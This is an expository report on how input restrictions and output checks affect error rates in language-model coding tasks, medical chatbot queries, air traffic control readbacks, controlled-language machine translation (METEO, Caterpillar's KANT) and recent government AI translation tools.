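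One example is a task to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list that can contain whole numbers, decimals and text. The description doesn't specify which types to consider. On every attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

Richter and Papadakis asked three models for ten programs per task and ran the programs on the same inputs to see whether they behaved alike. On the original version of MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, all ten programs agreed on a wrong solution for more than 10% of tasks. The share rose to between 23% and 55% on versions with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, depending on the model and the kind of defect.

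More attempts help only slowly. If a reading appears in a share s of a model's answers, the chance that k answers all miss it is

(1 − s)^k

If a reading appears in a quarter of answers, a sample of ten will miss it about 6% of the time. About 300 answers are needed for a 95% chance of seeing a reading that appears in 1% of them. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of sampling that many answers for each of 378 small tasks at $391, compared with $1.30 for answering each task once. More samples will not reveal the right reading if the model never produces it.

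They also simulated a system that asks a question whenever the programs disagree. On the ambiguous tasks, asking questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36% to 51%, but with the original descriptions the rate was 76%. For 23% of these tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question. The questions were often about the wrong thing. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the system asks about empty lists.

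### Wording in medical messages

A company can give its employees a template, but it has little control over how its customers write. This matters in medicine. According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 43 million people in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month, with no clinician in between. The paper also warns that typing errors make the answers worse. Such errors did little harm in Akli's programming tests, but that result may not carry over to a misspelled drug name.

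Informal language seems to be a smaller problem. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) describes ChatGPT correctly turning "feels like pins and needles in my arms" into the medical term paraesthesia. Training data includes forums as well as textbooks, so models can interpret many everyday words for symptoms.

Tone can still change a model's medical advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite patients' messages to sound unsure ("kind of", "maybe") or more colorful ("wow", "really"). Four older models, including GPT-4, then decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor or have tests. The models' recommendations changed more with the style than those of 36 medical students did.

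That study measured how much advice changed but had no record of which advice was right, and the students often disagreed with each other. An added "maybe" can also carry information, since a patient who is unsure about chest pain is in a different position from one who is certain. The clearest difference was that the models recommended managing at home less often than the students did, by about 37 percentage points on average. This had nothing to do with style, so rewording the messages wouldn't correct it.

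Missing facts have a clearer effect. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that leaving out physical examination results notably reduced accuracy, while leaving out demographic details barely mattered on simpler tasks. An online form can ask for a temperature or a list of medicines, but it can't obtain the results of an examination that hasn't happened.

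### Errors that remain with complete input

Comparing results on the same tasks with complete and incomplete input roughly separates errors that better input can prevent from errors caused by the model.

| Experiment | Measure | Incomplete or vague input | Complete input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues, factual questions | Wrong answers, all prompts | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, vague rules | Task not finished within the rules | 66.3% | 23.5% |
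| Richter and Papadakis, ambiguous simple tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Wrong program at first attempt | 56.0% | 20.3% |
| Akli and colleagues, short descriptions, one constraint removed, Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong program | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Akli and colleagues, long descriptions, one constraint removed, Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong program | 50.4% | 48.9% |

The last column shows the errors that input design can't prevent. They range from 4% to almost half, so there is no general figure for how safe complete input makes a system. On short, simple programming tasks, most of the errors in the incomplete versions came from the missing information, but on competition problems nearly all of them came from the model failing to solve problems it had interpreted well enough.

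Neither column is exact. The last one includes some errors that better input could still prevent, because even the original descriptions contain ambiguities like the one about the maximum value. The gap between the columns is probably larger than it would be in practice, since real users may leave out less information than the researchers deliberately removed. A company can estimate its own gap by having someone who knows the subject fill in what is missing from a sample of real requests, then comparing the errors on both versions.

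The gap may also close more slowly than the gains from rules shrank in translation, because a model has no direct information about a preference or prohibition that nobody has stated. A better model can only infer such requirements more accurately or request clarification more often. In Yang's tests, the reasoning model o3-mini reliably met 45% of the unstated requirements, compared with about 37% for the weaker Llama 3.3.

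## Recordings of air traffic control radio

Aviation combines a controlled language with a check on individual messages. The pilot usually repeats an instruction over the radio while the controller listens for mistakes, whereas a language model rarely repeats a prompt back to the user before acting on it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have counted the errors in recordings of ordinary radio traffic.

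### Fixed phrases and readbacks

The FAA's handbook for controllers prescribes the words for each kind of instruction. Much of this phraseology makes clear what a number refers to. "Three five zero" could be a direction, a speed or an altitude, so the controller says "heading three five zero", "three five zero knots" or "flight level three five zero" (35,000 feet). Controllers also pronounce most digits separately, so 12,000 feet is "one two thousand". The international rules reserve "take-off" for the permission to take off, partly because of a collision between two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, when one crew started its take-off without permission.

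The pilot answers with a readback, which repeats the instruction and adds the aircraft's call sign (its name on the radio, such as "United 56"). The controller compares the readback with the instruction and corrects the pilot if they differ. Researchers call a wrong repetition a readback error, and a controller's failure to correct it a hearback error.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, quote an exchange in which a pilot's readback revealed the controller's mistake. The controller told "Alaska 798" to climb to 15,000 feet. The pilot replied, "Sir that's Air Canada seven ninety eight for one five thousand." The controller thanked the pilot and repeated the instruction with the right name. If the pilot had answered only "roger", the wrong name would have gone uncorrected.

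Repeating an instruction requires holding it in memory. Prinzo and colleagues explain that sounds fade from memory after about two seconds unless the listener rehearses them, and that new words can overwrite earlier ones. Longer messages should therefore cause more errors, and most of the research on tapes has tested this prediction.

### Errors in the control tower

*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covers 48 hours of tape from ten US control towers, reviewed by a former controller and two pilots. The controllers sent 8,444 messages of substance, such as permission to land. Pilots asked for a repeat 78 times and made 19 errors reading messages back. Controllers corrected 12 of these errors and missed seven.

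Messages visibly failed to get through on 97 occasions. The pilot caught the problem 78 times by asking, and the controller caught it 12 times by listening. The other seven were readback errors that went uncorrected, fewer than one per thousand messages. In one of them, the controller told a pilot to fly heading 135 after taking off from runway 12. The pilot read back heading 120, and the controller later had to correct the aircraft's course.

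The tapes probably contain other errors that nobody could have noticed, because pilots answered 34% of the messages with only a word such as "roger" or a click of the microphone. If they misheard those messages as often as the ones they read back, there were about ten more errors. The true number may be lower, because most of these messages were short.

Pilots also answered 81 messages with a call sign other than the one the controller had used, and about half of these mismatches went uncorrected. In one case, a pilot accepted permission to land meant for another flight of the same airline. The flight numbers were 218 and 1018, and the mix-up caused no harm.

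### What a limit on message length could achieve

Cardosi's similar 1993 study covered en route control, which handles aircraft between airports. Pilots asked about or incorrectly read back 1% to 3% of messages with one to four pieces of information, and 8% of messages with five or more. The long messages made up 4% of the traffic but caused 26% of the readback errors.

A strict limit of four pieces of information per message could therefore have removed at most about a quarter of the readback errors. The actual reduction would be smaller because controllers would still have to send the same information. If they split each long message in two, and pilots made readback errors on the halves as often as on other short messages, errors from long messages would fall from 26% of the original total to about 6%, reducing total errors by about a fifth.

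Prinzo and colleagues give the most detailed figures on length. They analyzed about 52 hours of tape, recorded in 2003 and 2004, from the five busiest US terminal control facilities, which guide aircraft into and out of airports. They counted topics, such as a heading, a speed or an altitude, and scored readbacks strictly against the handbook, so a missing word could count as an error.

| Topics in the message | Share of messages | Faulty readbacks | Faulty readbacks per topic | Share of all faulty readbacks |
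|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 2 | 29% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 11% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 16% |
| 4 | 5% | 25.7% | 6.4% | 22% |

The fourth column divides the error rate by the number of topics, which shows where splitting a message would help. Up to three topics, a longer message is no riskier per topic than a short one. Three messages with one topic each would produce more faulty readbacks than one message with three topics (about 11.5% against 8.5%). At four topics, the risk per topic more than doubles. Splitting every four-topic message into two messages with two topics each would remove about 11% of all faulty readbacks.

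Even that estimate assumes that length caused the errors. Length was clearly linked to errors only on the approach to an airport, when pilots are busiest, and not on departure. A pilot busy configuring the aircraft might also get two short messages wrong. Splitting messages would also take up more time on a crowded frequency, which is why some controllers send long ones.

Simulator experiments can test the effect of message length because researchers control it. Prinzo and colleagues cite two that found more errors and more requests for repeats after longer messages. But they also cite a test in which airline pilots wrote down recorded instructions, and accuracy had no apparent relation to the number of items. The pilots correctly copied 92% of one eight-item instruction, but none of them correctly copied either item of a two-item instruction. Familiar place names and routine procedures probably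 matter as much as length.

Pilots know roughly what a tower will tell them, and this familiarity may also explain why Cardosi found little effect of message length in the tower tapes. Messages with five or more pieces of information accounted for 12 of the 19 errors, but they also carried a little over half of all the information. Pilots made no readback errors on messages with nine or more pieces. With only 19 errors, though, a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

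Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, repeated the work on 51 hours of en route tapes from 2006. As in the terminal study, they measured message length (the number of topics) separately from complexity (a count of nearly every meaningful word and digit). Greater complexity led pilots to leave out more words but did not significantly increase wrong or transposed numbers. Greater length increased both kinds of error. The researchers advised controllers to put no more than three topics in a message and to send route clearances separately.

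The terminal data support a limit of three topics per message, since the risk per topic rises only at four. But enforcing that limit on en route controllers would have changed almost nothing, because only about five of the 4,261 en route messages analyzed had four topics.

### How many errors the controller catches

The tower controllers caught 12 of 19 readback errors (63%), but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to over 80%. Two 1990s studies of terminal control, which Prinzo and Cardosi cite, found rates of about 50% and 60%.

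In the 2006 study, controllers corrected only 8% of readback errors (58 of 723). Much of the difference comes from the strict scoring. Almost two thirds of the errors were omissions, such as "one seventy" without "knots", and controllers corrected only eight of those. An approach controller can tell from context that 170 is a speed, and can see on radar whether the aircraft is slowing down. Researchers who sat beside controllers often heard them whisper "close enough". When Prinzo and colleagues scored the readbacks leniently, the share with errors fell from about 6% to 1.3%.

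Wrong numbers are a fairer test of the check. Controllers corrected 38 of the 128 cases in which a pilot substituted a wrong number, or 30%. Of those 38 corrections, 17 were to radio frequencies. A pilot who changes to the wrong frequency loses contact and has to come back and ask, which takes more of the controller's time than an immediate correction. Prinzo and colleagues suggest that controllers ignore some errors deliberately, but the recordings don't show whether a controller judged an uncorrected error harmless or didn't hear it.

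The check therefore catches between a third and two thirds of the errors that matter, below the 70% assumed in the earlier worked example. It still compares well with a length limit, which would remove roughly 10% to 20% of readback errors. Under strict scoring of the terminal tapes, the two look about equal (8% for the check, 11% for the limit), but most of the errors counted that way would not have misdirected an aircraft.

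### How closely people keep to the phrases

Both studies by Prinzo and colleagues also found that pilots depart from the prescribed wording. On the en route tapes, 71% of readbacks differed from it in some way. In most of these, the pilot only dropped a word such as "point" or "flight level", and only 4% of readbacks contained a wrong or transposed element. Some pilots used slang, such as "nineteen zip" for the frequency 119.0. On the terminal tapes, some gave an altitude of 3,500 feet as "three point five", a form meant for radio frequencies.

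The International Air Transport Association and the international associations of pilots and controllers asked their members about this. Werfelman (2012), in *Putting It Into Words*, reports the answers of 2,070 airline pilots and 568 controllers:

- 44% of pilots met non-standard phraseology at least once on every flight, and a majority of controllers met it at least once a day.
- Pilots said controllers sometimes missed mistakes in readbacks. Controllers' greatest complaint was that pilots didn't read instructions back properly.
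- Both groups named North America most often as the place where people ignored the standard phrases.

North America's ranking suggests that fluent English speakers are more likely to improvise. One pilot said that "most problems arise in so-called English-speaking countries". Pilots also gave an example of "to" being heard as "two". "Cleared to seven thousand" can sound like "cleared two-seven thousand", which is 20,000 feet higher.

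Some pilots also exchange written messages with controllers by data link, and 87% of those surveyed reported no communication problems with it. The other 13% most often mentioned free-text messages, unknown abbreviations, non-standard wording and ambiguous conditions. These complaints fit the idea that restricting the language helps. But the survey relied on pilots' memories, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

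It's harder to show that loose phrasing causes errors. Cardosi's analysts checked all 97 tower miscommunications for non-standard phraseology and found none. Prinzo and colleagues linked non-standard phraseology to 91 transmissions with readback errors on the terminal tapes, but their strict scoring counted some departures from the standard phrases as errors, so part of the link comes from the scoring method.

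A change meant to make the phrases clearer can also cause confusion. An FAA rule let controllers stress an altitude by repeating it in grouped form ("seventeen" after "one seven"). The Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a US government study of instructions to taxiing aircraft, warned that this could confuse foreign pilots, whose own languages may group numbers differently.

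### Errors that a correct readback hides

Checking a pilot's readback against the controller's instruction does not catch errors in the instruction itself. The Volpe Center lists sending a pilot to the wrong runway among the errors that controllers make, and a pilot who repeats that instruction perfectly passes the check. Similarly, reviewers who see only the pre-edited text when they check a translation can miss errors introduced by pre-editing.

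A pilot can also repeat an instruction correctly and then do something else, such as dialing the wrong frequency. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, attribute the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo to a crew that mistook its place in the departure order for permission to enter the runway. The crew had correctly read back an instruction to taxi to a holding point short of the runway.

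Sometimes the correction comes too late. On one of the terminal tapes, a pilot accepted a frequency change meant for another flight of the same airline and switched before the controller could correct the mistake.

Cardosi's tapes could not capture most errors of this kind, because the analysts studied each frequency for an hour at a time and did not follow flights from one controller to the next. The 48 hours of tape also contained only seven missed readback errors, too few to explain why controllers miss them. The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. In every recording, people used standard phraseology, at least loosely, and had the readback as a safeguard. Nobody has recorded similar traffic without the phrases or without the readbacks, so the tapes can't show how many errors either one prevents.

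### Programs that listen for errors

Several research groups are building software that compares each readback with the instruction and alerts the controller if they differ. This would add a check that isn't affected by fatigue or distraction.

Deng and colleagues use a language model to check pilots' readbacks of controllers' instructions. For each exchange, the system finds similar labeled examples and adds them to the model's prompt. The model infers what the controller and the pilot each meant, compares the critical values, and explains any mismatch. A separate small program flags exchanges that fit none of the known categories. On partly synthetic test data, the system classified 91% of exchanges correctly and produced the right correction for 97% of the faulty readbacks.

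An accuracy figure combines missed errors with false alarms, and false alarms matter a great deal on the radio because real errors are so rare. Suppose a program wrongly flagged 9% of correct readbacks. A controller in the towers Cardosi studied heard about 114 readbacks an hour, so the program would raise about ten false alarms an hour. A readback error occurred once every two and a half hours, and the controller missed one every seven hours. The controller would face more than 70 false alarms for each missed error the program caught, and would probably stop paying attention to the program. Deng and colleagues describe the same trade-off in HAAWAII, an earlier European project that checked readbacks in Icelandic airspace.

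These figures also apply only if the program has the right words. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a model to transcribe the radio directly and label each call sign, command and value. On recordings of Czech-accented traffic, it got 16.7% of the words wrong, about two in a typical twelve-word instruction. It labeled everything correctly in only 21 of 56 test samples it had not seen in training. It scored 0.955 out of 1 on call signs, but only about 0.67 on commands and values. Chung attributes part of this to inconsistent labels in the test data, where "at one four knots" and "one four knots" counted as different values.

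Chung also summarizes two earlier comparisons. In one, people judged readbacks with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system with 59.9%. In the other, a system detected more than 80% of errors in recordings that are not public. Chung's own model is a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, which is small by current standards, so larger models may well do better.

Pilots' loose phrasing makes it harder for a program to check readbacks. In one of Chung's examples, a controller in Prague told a flight to contact ground control on 121.9. The pilot repeated the frequency and a shortened call sign but left out "contact" and the airline's name. The program matched the numbers and correctly reported no error. A program that required the full wording would have flagged 71% of the readbacks on the 2006 en route tapes. One that ignored missing words would accept "down to two five zero",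 which could mean a speed or an altitude.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, built a test that takes this into account. Of its 1,000 constructed readbacks, 300 are correct, and 200 of those contain harmless filler words or numbers in a non-standard format. Some of the incorrect ones drop a condition, so that "climb FL250 before ALPHA" becomes "climb FL250". Forty controllers from three countries rated how serious different errors would be. Chang and colleagues used those ratings to score how well eight language models understood instructions, and found that the usual scores made the models look much more reliable than they were. For example, a model that turned an instruction to descend to flight level 240 into one for 250 got 68% credit under a weighted average but 2% under their stricter score. They warn against using the test to predict performance on live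 traffic, where nearly all readbacks are correct.

A program accurate enough to be useful would be a second check alongside the controller. Deng and colleagues present their program as a complement to the readback. The Volpe Center researchers, who knew that errors were rare on the earlier tapes, recommended shorter instructions and more training in listening to readbacks. Some pilots in the associations' survey said controllers had told them to listen without reading back, and they considered this unacceptable.

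Aviation's low rate of uncorrected errors therefore results from restricted phrases, trained speakers, readbacks and radar together. Even professionals using those phrases made errors that had to be caught, so the low rate doesn't justify removing the check. A company that restricts its input and publishes the output unreviewed, as some translation services do, can't cite air traffic control's safety record as evidence that restricting the input is enough.

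## Services that publish machine output unreviewed

In May 1977 the Canadian government began publishing French weather forecasts that a computer had translated from English. Most sentences went out without review by a translator. The system, METEO, ran in successive versions until 2001, and it is the best historical evidence for the claim that output from well-constrained input needs no review. METEO did little to change what forecasters wrote. It rejected any sentence it couldn't analyze, and people translated those.

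### Weather bulletins in Canada

Forecasts were so repetitive that few translators stayed in the government's weather section for more than six months, and one of them suggested that a machine might do the work (Thouin, 1982, *The METEO System*). In 1975 the Translation Bureau, the federal translation service, hired a research group at the University of Montreal to build the system. Thouin's company finished and maintained the software.

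A typical bulletin contains sentences such as "VARIABLE CLOUDINESS WITH FLURRIES" and "HIGH NEAR MINUS 7". Most sentences state one weather condition or a change from one to another. *From the Real World to Real Words* (2005) found that 89% of the English sentences in a collection of forecasts had only one French translation. This partly reflects METEO's own consistency, since METEO had probably produced most of the French.

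METEO filtered its input twice. It first read a code on each message and accepted only certain types, such as regional and marine forecasts. General weather summaries and ice warnings went straight to human translators. It then analyzed the accepted messages sentence by sentence. If a sentence contained a word missing from the dictionary, had two possible readings or used a construction outside the grammar, the program passed it to a translator. It never produced a partial translation or several alternatives.

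Thouin's figures for a normal day give this division of labor:

| Words per day | Who translated them |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | Translators, because METEO didn't accept that type of message |
| About 2,200 | Translators, after METEO rejected the sentence |
| About 8,800 | METEO, and nobody reread the result |

The program handled 80% of the words it received and about half of the section's total. The 80% is the share that got past the filter, though people often quote it as a measure of accuracy. Thouin gives no error rate for the sentences that passed. During the first three years, translators read printouts of the translated forecasts to find weaknesses, so the unreviewed service depended on a long period of review. Thouin still wanted translators to be able to reread and correct the sentences that passed, and thought it "unwise, to say the least" to give up that control.

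Many of the rejected sentences came from forecasters who ignored the rules for writing bulletins. Those rules were older than METEO, and the developers built the system to fit them. Thouin concluded that stricter rules written for the machine would have been a mistake. A forecaster's misspelling took a translator a little time to deal with, but it didn't reach the public as a wrong forecast.

The Montreal group next tried the method on aircraft maintenance manuals, a far larger subject. Evaluators rated the new system's translations at about 80% of the score of human ones, but it produced no translation for about a third of the sentences. Elhuyar, a Basque foundation, notes in an article on language technology that later adaptations of METEO to other subjects never matched its quality. In 1993 Canada introduced the Forecast Generator. Forecasters corrected a map of the weather data and the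 program wrote the forecast from the map, so there was no English sentence for a machine to misinterpret.

### Caterpillar's rule checker

Caterpillar's rule checker used the same parser as KANT, the translation system, so KANT could analyze any sentence that passed. Rejected sentences went back to their authors. Hayes, Maxwell and Schmandt (1996) write in *Controlled English Advantages for Translated and Original English Documents* that ignoring the rules was likely to produce a missing or incorrect translation.

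If the parser found no valid analysis, the author had to rewrite the sentence. If it found several, the checker asked the author to choose, for example between charging a battery and pressurizing a gas container as the meaning of "charge". The checker stored the answer as a hidden marker in the text, and KANT used it when translating. Without an answer, KANT still had to produce one translation, and it relied on weak rules of thumb, according to Nyberg and Mitamura's *Controlled Language and Knowledge-Based Machine Translation* (1996).

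The filter removed nearly all the ambiguity that the parser could detect. In *Controlled English for Knowledge-Based MT*, Mitamura and Nyberg (1995) tested it on about 750 sentences. With a general vocabulary and grammar, the parser found 27 analyses per sentence on average. With a restricted vocabulary and grammar and the writer's answers, it found 1.04. Restricting the vocabulary helped most.

English to French, the first language pair, was translated correctly for 90% of controlled sentences in a strict evaluation, while the developers were still tuning the system. The small test in 1991 had found no errors. Kamprath, Adolphson and colleagues (1998), in *Controlled Language for Multilingual Document Production*, describe the aim as reducing manual translation to "minimal postediting", whereas the earlier promise was that no postediting would be needed.

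Some errors got through because the checker misparsed a sentence and approved it. Caterpillar's rules allowed adverbs to modify only verbs, so in "Do not stand directly under a hoist", the parser attached "directly" to "stand", although the author meant the area directly under the hoist. The checker approved the sentence because it had found one valid analysis, and KANT translated the wrong meaning. Mitamura and Nyberg were considering having the program show its analysis of certain risky constructions and ask the author to confirm it.

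Authors also found ways around the filter. Caterpillar couldn't always add terms for new products to the dictionary in time, so it let authors publish documents without approval when a term was missing. Kamprath and colleagues report that this tempted authors to skip the check for any text that contained a missing term. The company responded by letting the checker ignore the unknown term and test the rest of the sentence. Authors also sometimes chose the wrong meaning when the checker prompted them, and could write approved sentences that were wrong or incomprehensible. Caterpillar therefore had editors review finished documents, a step it considered essential, so input control had moved some of the human review to the English text.

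Few other companies could copy Caterpillar's approach. Caterpillar produced more than 100,000 new pages a year for translation into as many as 35 languages, and about 150 authors wrote them in one building. Hayes and colleagues approached several other companies, but none had a central writing department, so none could promise that every author would follow the rules. For one of them, Diebold, which made security equipment and cash machines, they combined a looser controlled English with human translators and expected to cut translation costs by about 25%.

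### Rejecting input and rewriting it

A filter like METEO's doesn't change the text, so it has no break rate, unlike the rewriting rules tested on translation systems. It can waste a translator's time on a sentence the machine would have got right, without causing the machine to get it wrong.

Suppose a system gets a share p of its inputs wrong. A filter rejects a share r of the inputs that would go wrong and a share q of those that would go right. The error rate among the outputs that remain is

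p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The error rate after filtering is lower than p whenever r is larger than q, meaning the filter rejects bad cases more often than good ones. This condition doesn't depend on the baseline error rate, whereas the condition for a rewriting rule does.

In an invented example, a filter rejects 90% of the inputs that would go wrong and about 12% of those that would go right.

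| Baseline error rate | Rejected, per 1,000 inputs | Errors among published outputs | Good inputs rejected for each bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 1.2 |
| 2% | 138 | 2 of 862 (0.2%) | 6.7 |

As the model improves, the filter rejects more inputs that the model could have handled, though it never becomes harmful. This waste is still a serious problem for a business, because it has to pay someone to handle the rejected inputs, which it wanted to avoid.

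The advantage shrinks if authors have to rewrite what the filter rejects, as they did at Caterpillar, because some rewrites change the meaning. An author who has failed twice to get a sentence approved may accept any wording that passes, even if it says something slightly different.

The result depends on r, which neither Thouin nor the KANT researchers measured. Both filters rejected unfamiliar words and grammar, but they could not reject a sentence with familiar words and grammar that the program misinterpreted. Accepted sentences rarely had a second meaning in METEO because its language was so narrow, but Caterpillar's 70,000 terms allowed much more ambiguity.

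A neural translator or language model usually has no such filter. METEO failed visibly on any word missing from its dictionary, but a neural system will produce a fluent sentence from almost any input. A company that wants METEO's protection has to build the filter separately, for example by accepting only sentence patterns it has tested, and decide who handles the sentences the filter rejects.

### Services that accept any text

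From the early 2000s, Microsoft published raw, unfiltered machine translations of its online support articles because it had too many to translate by hand. It included a notice warning readers that the text might contain mistakes in vocabulary, grammar or syntax. In the company's surveys, readers of the translations said an article had solved their problem nearly as often as readers of the English originals did.

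The surveys measured usefulness, and only among people who chose to answer. Readers can find a clumsy article useful, which would explain why the survey results were so much better than the scores Microsoft's raters gave its translations in 2007. Support articles also suit raw translation unusually well. Many readers could do the checking the notice asked for, because they could open the English version and find out within minutes whether the fix worked. A failed attempt rarely does lasting damage.

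A controlled language is unlikely to protect a service that has to accept text on any subject. In *Can Controlled Languages Scale to the Web?*, Pool (2006) looked for controlled languages that could express general statements on the web. Only four of 41 candidates covered more than one subject area and had enough documentation to evaluate. On a sample of statements about health and human rights, each of the four either couldn't express some of them or wasn't precise enough. Nyberg and Mitamura found that restricting vocabulary achieves less as the subject widens, because authors use words in senses that nobody has encoded.

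### Hospital discharge instructions

A patient who goes home with a mistranslated instruction gets much less feedback than someone following a support article. A wrong dose may have no visible effect for days, and a patient who can't read English can't check the original. Hospitals have professional translators for standard leaflets, but doctors write many instructions for individual patients just before they leave.

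The research covers systems from before 2025, so its results are now historical. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) found that both systems did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but clearly worse in Haitian Creole. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), native speakers judged translations of 20 common instructions. Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish, about 82% in Chinese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian.

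Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations...*, also rated the harm, using 100 sets of real instructions from an emergency department, containing 647 sentences.

| Language | Sentences translated accurately | Sentences that could cause significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92% | 2% |
| Chinese | 81% | 8% |

Each patient received a whole set of instructions, about six or seven sentences long. If harmful errors were spread evenly, about 12% of Spanish-speaking patients and 42% of Chinese-speaking patients would have received at least one. Errors tend to cluster in difficult texts, so the true shares were probably lower, but they were still much higher than the rates per sentence.

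None of the three teams rewrote the instructions in simpler English and translated them again, so nobody knows how much simpler text would have helped. It would probably have helped somewhat, because Khoong and colleagues traced some errors to typing and grammar mistakes in the English, and correcting such mistakes also helped in the translation experiments. But wording is unlikely to explain the large difference in error rates between languages. Google Translate was weaker in Armenian than in Spanish, and it lost the meaning of the same 20 English instructions in 45% of cases in Armenian and 6% in Spanish.

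Newer models are much better, and the gap between common and rare languages has probably narrowed. A hospital would still need to test each language separately, because good results in Spanish are weak evidence of good results in Haitian Creole.

### Public bodies in 2026

The Canadian government's METEO system rejected any text it couldn't handle, but the government now has an AI tool that translates a much wider range of text. *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (Government of Canada, 2026) announced in June that the tool was available across the public service. In November, *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (MobileSyrup, 2026) reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months.

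An error report of this kind can't show the tool's error rate, which also depends on how many texts it translated, and it doesn't show how many of the errors reached the public. Clearer source text would probably prevent some errors, as it did in the translation experiments. But a tool for a whole government has to accept emails, legal text and technical reports from writers with no common training, and Caterpillar's approach didn't work elsewhere under these conditions. Employees who use the tool because their French is weak are also less able to notice bad French.

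The number of people who could check machine output is falling. The Translation Bureau plans to lose 339 employees over five years by not replacing those who retire or resign (Morrison, 2026, *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*). METEO also reduced the need for translators, but enough stayed on duty to translate every sentence it rejected.

*NOAA Bets on AI to Translate Weather Warnings* (Watts, 2026) reports that the US National Weather Service has begun translating its warnings with AI. Of the current public uses, this is the closest to METEO, because warnings are short, repetitive and written by trained staff. The agency could translate a set of standard warnings in advance, have people check them once, and then fill in only places and times. It had long issued warnings almost exclusively in English, so some awkward wording is acceptable when many people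 would otherwise have no translation. But an instruction to leave that is mistranslated as an instruction to stay could be worse than English people can't read.

Clearer input would have prevented some known failures but not others. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a blog post by a professional interpreter, collects several failures from recent years. In one, a court excluded evidence because a machine hadn't conveyed what a police officer was asking. In a well-known case of this type from Kansas in 2018, Google Translate turned an officer's "Can I search the car?" into Spanish that literally asked whether he could find the car. "Search" has two common Spanish translations, and "Can I look inside your car?" would probably have avoided the problem. A dictionary that gives each word one meaning is meant to prevent this kind of error.

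In another case on the list, police arrested a man after software translated a harmless greeting as a threat. A greeting is already short and simple, and the man who wrote it did not know that a machine would translate it for the police. Someone who knew the language could have prevented the arrest by reading the original. The post also describes an international broadcaster that dropped its AI translation service after a politically damaging mistake.

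Governments have also published text that a language model wrote. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or semi-official documents. A clearer request wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a model can interpret the request correctly and still invent a reference. Somebody has to look up each source cited in the output, and a program can do part of that work by searching a library catalogue.

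Restricted input doesn't protect automated decisions. Policy Options' *Carney's AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance from early automated systems. People usually apply for such services on forms with fixed fields, which restrict input about as much as possible.

All of these cases became known because somebody was harmed, embarrassed or able to read both languages. Most errors in unreviewed output go unreported. A patient who takes the wrong dose and recovers may never report the translation error, and a reader who gives up on a confusing page leaves no record. Published incidents therefore understate the number of errors and overrepresent the dramatic ones, which makes them a poor guide to which input rules would prevent the most harm.

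A service can estimate its error rate by having a qualified person check a random sample of its outputs. The sample has to come from real use, each language needs its own sample, and the checker has to compare each output with the original text. If a sample of 300 contains no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a service that publishes 100,000 outputs a year would still publish 1,000 with serious errors.

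## Moving responsibility to the person who writes the input

When nobody reviews the output, a company can still hold the author of the source text responsible for it. The author follows the rules, gets the text past the rule checker and takes the blame if the output is wrong. Caterpillar came close to this arrangement. A manager applies the same idea informally by telling staff that a bad chatbot answer means they wrote a bad prompt.

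### The case for the author

The work of checking output grows with every language, but the source is written only once. The farm machinery manuals that Oksanen studied exist in 16 to 26 languages each. Checking one manual in 20 languages can take 20 reviewers who each read one of the languages and understand the machine, and manufacturers rarely have them. If a writer clarifies an English sentence once, all 20 translations may improve.

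Suppose that clarifying a sentence takes the author w minutes and removes a share g of the errors in every language, after subtracting the errors it introduces. Reviewing one translation of the sentence takes v minutes and removes a share d. With L languages, the author's work costs less per error removed if

L > (w/v) × (d/g)

If the author needs five minutes, and a reviewer needs one minute per language and catches 70% of errors, then which of them spends less time per error removed depends on g, the share of errors the author removes. Marzouk's nine rules removed a net 22% of errors across five translation systems in 2016. At that rate, the author would spend less time per error from 16 languages up. But the same rules did nothing useful for the one neural system in that test, and if g is zero, no number of languages is enough. The formula also ignores how many errors remain, which at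 these rates is 78% with the author and 30% with the reviewer.

A rule checker can also record which sentences broke a rule, who rewrote them, and which meaning the author chose when the program flagged an ambiguous word. If a translated manual turns out to be wrong, the company can look up whether the author chose the wrong meaning or the software failed to use the right one. A reviewer's signature on a finished translation doesn't provide that information.

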